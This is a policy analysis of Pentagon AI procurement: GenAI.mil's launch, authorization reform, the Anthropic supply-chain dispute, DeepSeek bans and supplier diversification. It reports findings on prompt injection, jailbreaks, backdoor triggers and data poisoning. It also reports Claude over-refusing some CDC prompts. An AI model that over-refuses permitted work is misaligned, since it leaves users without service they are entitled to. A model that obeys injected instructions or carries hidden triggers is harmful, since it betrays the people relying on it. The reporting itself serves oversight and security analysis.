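The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025, with Google's Gemini as its only model. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced on February 9 that ChatGPT would follow. Nextgov's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in 'early July'* (2026) quotes OpenAI's Mohammed Husain, who said on June 16 that it would go live "extremely soon". Around July 1, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, was still looking forward to adding new models, according to ExecutiveGov. ChatGPT Mil arrived on August 31, nearly seven months after the announcement and about eight weeks later than OpenAI had expected. Grok arrived the same day, though Pentagon leaders had promised it for "early 2026", according to DefenseScoop.

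An unnamed former defense official who had taken part in such tests described the procedure in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). DISA builds the environment, which involves finding computing capacity, tracking users and their security conditions, and anticipating what they will ask for. Meanwhile, the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. Both tasks are real security work, and the official called the process "arduous".

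Nextgov's and Vincent's accounts of the launch give no test results and no reason for the extra eight weeks. The NSA may have found a dangerous flaw, the paperwork may have gone unprocessed, or the Pentagon may have wanted to launch both chatbots together. The case therefore can't count as evidence for either side.

The delay probably did little harm, because staff already had Gemini. Military Times' *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (2026) repeats the department's favorite example, in which nine Army writers used GenAI.mil to produce an exercise order in six weeks. The department says this traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. It gave the example in May, more than three months before the platform added ChatGPT. A leak, however, could affect many of the platform's users.

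The approval also covers less than its users may assume. According to eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform*, it covers the environment and the information allowed in it, not whether a model is accurate or suits a particular task. OpenAI says that data on the platform stays in the government's environment and isn't used to train its public or commercial models. Even so, Military Times reports that Navy guidance bars personal and health information from the platform.

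### The risk of waiting and the risk of rushing

The most serious criticism of slow approvals is that they lead to deaths. CSET quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because of faulty software while fixes waited for an ATO. The quotation comes from a podcast with Bryon Kroger, whose company promotes continuous authorization, and CSET doesn't name an incident, date or system. The claim may be true, but it is one person's belief, and outsiders can't check it.

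An Amazon Web Services employee told CSET that long approvals can also delay more secure designs for the company's Secret and Top Secret clouds, because each cloud has to meet its own standards.

Delaying a new system mainly postpones its benefits, because a system that isn't running can't leak anything. Delaying a repair also gives attackers more time to exploit the old flaw. Suppose the maintenance agency redesigns its login system to remove a known flaw, and the change is large enough to need a new authorization. The redesign has a 10% chance of causing a serious leak without an assessment and a 6% chance with one. If attackers have a 1% chance each month of exploiting the old flaw, waiting about four months for the assessment adds as much risk as the assessment removes. If AI tools help attackers find and use flaws twice as fast, a wait of about two months adds the same risk.

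These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats both kinds of leak as equally harmful. A longer wait makes sense if the redesign would put many more reports within an attacker's reach. But faster attacks strengthen the case for approving a waiting repair quickly. They also make an unassessed system more dangerous, since attackers can find its flaws faster. It is therefore sensible to assess the system sooner, rather than leave it in a long queue or waive the assessment.

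### Proposals for faster approvals

Congress set mandatory timelines for approvals in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026. The act also lets programs appeal when an approval stalls and requires officials to justify delays in writing. CSET considers it the only reform so far that directly holds officials accountable for delays. A deadline could backfire if an official with too few assessors approves a system she hasn't understood, or rejects it just to meet the deadline.

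CSET wants agencies to publish which controls they consider critical and which kinds of system each official may authorize. The maintenance agency could then put the requirements into its contracts before building starts. CSET answers the objection that publication would help attackers by citing a principle from cryptography, that a good design stays safe even if everything but the keys is public. This argument is convincing for a rule such as "encrypt the weights" but less so for the whole list, because an attacker could learn from it which controls agencies treat as less important. CSET also wants all compliance evidence in one machine-readable format, so that officials can reuse it without retyping it.

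Its most ambitious proposal is to have AI agents attack each system continuously, from development until retirement. Once a system met the critical controls, these attacks would replace the checklist for the remaining controls. Compliance staff would learn to supervise the agents instead of trying to master every technology. The agents could quickly find a shared password or a badly configured server, but they would probably miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger. CSET acknowledges that people may trust the agents too much and that the agents need guardrails to keep them from harming the systems they test. It cites no trial comparing such agents with skilled human testers, so it would be premature to replace the remaining checks with agents.

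CSET would also have defense and intelligence officials accept each other's approvals by default. This would apply to defined classes of system that meet the critical controls, with exceptions such as nuclear command and fighter aircraft. A separate AI agent could collect assessments from across the government and warn each system's defenders of new flaws. CSET would test that agent only on low-impact, unclassified systems at first, because a collection of weaknesses from across the government would be valuable to spies.

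Under presumed reciprocity, one official's wrong approval could spread across the military, whereas today it affects the units that official is responsible for. CSET itself describes "authorizing official shopping," in which applicants look for officials who seem to demand less. If each official independently had a 5% chance of wrongly approving a certain weak system, an applicant who could try five officials would have a 23% chance of getting it approved. A public list of officials would make this shopping easier. Requiring applicants to disclose earlier refusals would help, as would letting any official suspend the shared approval.

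In January 2025, the Defense Innovation Board proposed going much further by skipping compliance work before authorization. Vendors would compete on performance and be fined if something went wrong. Small companies could enter the market without first spending a year on paperwork. Britain has also given up accreditation, but it relies on accountable owners rather than fines.

Fines can't undo a leak, as CSET objects, and they deter carelessness only if the government can trace the harm to the vendor. If it traced one leak in ten, a fine would have to be ten times the damage to make a vendor take the full risk into account, and a start-up worth $20 million can't pay a $500 million fine. The board's approach suits software whose failures are visible, limited and easy to repair. CSET itself accepts a version of it for systems that have passed an initial assessment and that engineers can update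 in the field.

### Measurements that would settle the dispute

The easiest step would be to record five dates for every system: when the team first looked for an official, when it submitted a complete package, when the assessment began and ended, and when the official decided. Agencies could then distinguish time spent waiting from time spent on assessment. They should also record which serious flaws assessors found and whether the team fixed them before approval. If most assessments led to important repairs, the case for long approvals would be much stronger.

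A test team could plant known flaws in practice systems and count how many the assessors catch. Some of the flaws should be specific to AI, such as a training folder that anyone can edit. If assessors given three months caught no more flaws than assessors given two weeks, the extra time would be hard to justify.

Comparing breaches in systems approved quickly and slowly isn't enough to show whether long approvals make systems safer, because officials probably take longer over riskier systems. A fairer test would randomly assign low-risk systems to a short or a long process, both with a real assessment, and have the same independent team attack all of them six months after approval. The study would need about 150 systems in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 40% to 25% in the share of systems with a serious flaw. That is feasible in a department where one official may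 be responsible for hundreds of systems.

Porchia and Finkenstadt suggest comparing the traditional, fast-track and continuous processes by approval time, compliance ratings and use of resources. Those measures would show which process uses the least time and resources, but a system can score well on all three and still be easy to break into. The 2026 law requires regular reports to Congress on approvals, denials and workforce qualifications. Congress could also ask how many approved systems an independent team later broke into, and how long the repairs took.

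## Which suppliers may a government rely on, and on what terms?

An approval doesn't oblige a supplier to keep supplying. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 the government authorized its AI model, Claude, for sensitive unclassified work at impact levels 4 and 5. Nine months later the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the dispute.

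A supplier can fail its customer in three ways. An attacker may break into an honest company and tamper with what it ships, as happened with LiteLLM. A foreign government may press a company to tamper with its own model or hand over customers' questions. Or a company may openly refuse certain uses or stop selling altogether. Signatures and build records help somewhat against a break-in, but not against a developer acting on its government's orders, because it would sign the tampered model with its real key. Scans can't predict whether a supplier will still be willing to sell to the maintenance agency next year.

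### Two laws for excluding a supplier

An agency that dislikes a supplier can normally buy from another one. But if a contractor has built the maintenance system around the unwanted supplier's model, that model is still on the network. Exclusion laws deal with this by keeping the supplier out of other companies' products too. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that Secretary Pete Hegseth used two such laws against Anthropic. (CCIA is a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court.)

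| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct counts | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious unwanted functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Where a supplier can challenge it | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
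| Result for Anthropic | Designation set aside in August 2026 | Exclusion upheld in September 2026 |

Congress wrote the older law with foreign saboteurs in mind, so the secretary can skip the usual procedures for barring a contractor. But he must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

### "All lawful purposes"

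The dispute began in the fall of 2025, during talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions on military use but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law doesn't address the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. It objected to autonomous warfare partly because it didn't believe Claude was reliable enough yet, and a mistake could be grave. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it switch suppliers if it couldn't accept the limits.

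The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It held that the law already limits what the military may do and that a company shouldn't add limits of its own. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had proposed that the department call the company in real time whenever it needed an exception. An officer in the middle of an operation would understandably not want to make that call. Michael also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record link this to the capture of Venezuela's president in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

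The worry about refusals had some basis. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this, and the court record contains no sign of malice. An early analysis in Lawfare, a legal publication, accepted that Claude posed "some concerning vendor reliability issues" but concluded that the designation went beyond what the law allows.

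On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept his terms. He threatened otherwise to designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for compelling companies to supply the government. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. Government lawyers later conceded that this order had no basis in statute.

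### Possible sabotage, not actual sabotage

Michael's four-page memo warned that Claude "could contain hidden biases or backdoors" and that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a war, but the Pentagon never alleged that anyone had compromised the model. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't access a model once the department has deployed it. It can't see the prompts, change the weights or shut the model down. It also can't enforce its two restrictions technically, because they exist only in the contract.

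The government then shifted to arguing that Anthropic might poison future versions before delivery. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, noted that the department and its cloud providers test each new version, and that the record didn't explain why those tests would be inadequate. A test can easily miss a backdoor with an unknown trigger, but this is equally true for models from the companies that replaced Anthropic. The government conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted the company.

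### Two courts, two answers

On August 27 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She held that openly refusing a contract term is not sabotage or subversion, and that the government had punished the company for criticizing it in public. She also found no sign that the department had really considered less intrusive measures. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had written to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin left the department free to choose another supplier. The government planned to appeal, according to *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* (Stanciuc, 2026).

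On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act by two votes to one. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform national security functions. The majority held that to "manipulate" a product means only to arrange or control it skillfully, whatever the motive, and that Anthropic does this whenever it trains a new version. In the majority's view, it didn't matter that the company couldn't change the deployed version, because the department can't rely on models "trapped in amber".

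Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate", in a list that includes "sabotage", covers only deceptive and subversive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

The rulings are compatible on the meaning of the two laws, since the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. They conflict on why the department acted. Lin found that it was retaliating for speech, while the majority found that it was responding to a refused contract term. The majority's definition is also so broad that almost any AI developer could meet it, since most train their models to refuse some requests. An authorizing official can therefore learn little from the label alone about whether a model is dangerous.

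Anthropic asked the full court on October 13 to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. The exclusion is still in force. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the court refused to suspend it in April, weighing one company's financial losses against judges managing the military's AI supply during a war.

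### Six months to change suppliers

In early March the Pentagon gave its organizations 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The move was still incomplete on September 10, about a week after the deadline. Vincent reports that Michael expected the remaining classified work to move by the end of the month, but there seems to be no public confirmation that it did. Work on Maven, the military's data analysis system from the contractor Palantir, had moved months earlier. Michael said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster, though he is not a neutral source.

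He also said that, whatever one thinks of the dispute, the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model". That seems right. If the world's best-funded military needs more than six months to change suppliers under direct orders, a 90-day notice clause gives little protection to a smaller agency with one supplier.

### Chinese models

Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025. In the United States, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. DeepSeek's app sends users' questions to servers in China, where the state can demand those questions. The company also publishes its models' weights. A downloaded copy on an isolated network sends nothing to China, but it still has whatever behavior the developer trained into it.

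Public tests have found weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, though no proven backdoor. In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that AI agents built with DeepSeek's most secure model at the time were on average 12 times as likely as agents built with leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from their task. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt that gets around safety training, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The first result matters more to the maintenance agency, because anyone who files a report could hide an instruction in it.

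In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike found something closer to a trigger in DeepSeek-R1. The model wrote code with serious flaws in response to 19% of neutral requests, but 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. Either way, a customer in Tibet would get worse code, and a tester who never mentioned Tibet would miss the problem.

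DeepSeek has since replaced these models, so the figures don't describe its current ones. A ban by company name also doesn't cover another firm that fine-tunes DeepSeek's weights and sells the result under its own brand, or trains a model on DeepSeek's answers. Draganov and colleagues showed that training on answers can pass a hidden preference from one company's model to another's. To enforce a ban, an official needs to know the base model and the source of any synthetic training data, which many suppliers don't disclose.

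### Security requirements for contractors

The same defense act directs the Pentagon to create and apply a security framework for the AI it buys, according to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* (2026). Section 1513 requires the framework to cover risks including insiders, poisoned data, tampering and theft. The Pentagon is supposed to add the new requirements to its existing cybersecurity rules for contractors.

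Crowell & Moring, a law firm, expected the Pentagon to borrow from NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which adds AI priorities to NIST's general cybersecurity framework. In January that profile was only a preliminary draft. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a finished framework of its own, so contractors still depend mainly on older rules and the September software instruction. Strict requirements could drive out small suppliers and leave the Pentagon more dependent on the few that remain. Such requirements wouldn't have prevented the dispute with Anthropic, because it wasn't about how well the company guarded its models.

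### Several suppliers, open weights or a national model

Each way of reducing dependence changes how much the agency has to assess and where poisoned parts could enter:

| Arrangement | If a supplier withdraws | Models to assess | Exposure to poisoned parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One commercial supplier | Work stops or moves in a hurry | One, plus each update | One company's data, staff and build process |
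| Three commercial suppliers | Work moves to a model already approved | Three, plus each update | Three companies, with some shared libraries and web text |
| Open weights held by the government | The current version keeps running | One, whenever the agency chooses to change it | One fixed file, which outside researchers can also examine |
| National model | Only the government can end it | One, with full training records | The government's own staff, plus outside libraries, web text and chips |

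Suppose the maintenance agency uses three base models, and each supplier independently has a 10% chance of withdrawing in a given year. The chance of losing all three that year is 0.1%. But the agency must now test 36 monthly models a year instead of 12. If each base model has a 2% chance of containing a backdoor, the chance that at least one does rises from 2% to about 6%. This increases the risk of a leak, because a single backdoored model with access to the reports is enough to cause one.

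To help catch bad advice, the agency could put each important question to two models from different developers and send disagreements to a mechanic. A trigger planted by one developer would probably not work on the other's model. The comparison fails if both models learned the same backdoor from the same web pages or from the agency's own poisoned reports.

Open weights are the simplest protection against withdrawal, since the developer can't take back a file. But a fixed model falls behind, as Katsas described, and bans on Chinese developers leave fewer open models to choose from. A commercial supplier could instead deposit its weights with the government and allow their use for two years after the relationship ends, though it would worry about theft.

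A national model gives assessors the training records they usually lack, and inspectors could repeat parts of the training. But it is expensive and brings back reliance on a single source. If every agency uses it, one corrupt insider could put the same backdoor into all their systems.

The agency should settle the permitted uses before it builds anything around a model, whichever arrangement it chooses. Its contract needs a notice period longer than a migration would realistically take, and the right to keep running the last approved version until the migration ends. The agency can also add lawful but sensitive tasks to the monthly release gate, so that it finds new restrictions before a mechanic or planner does.
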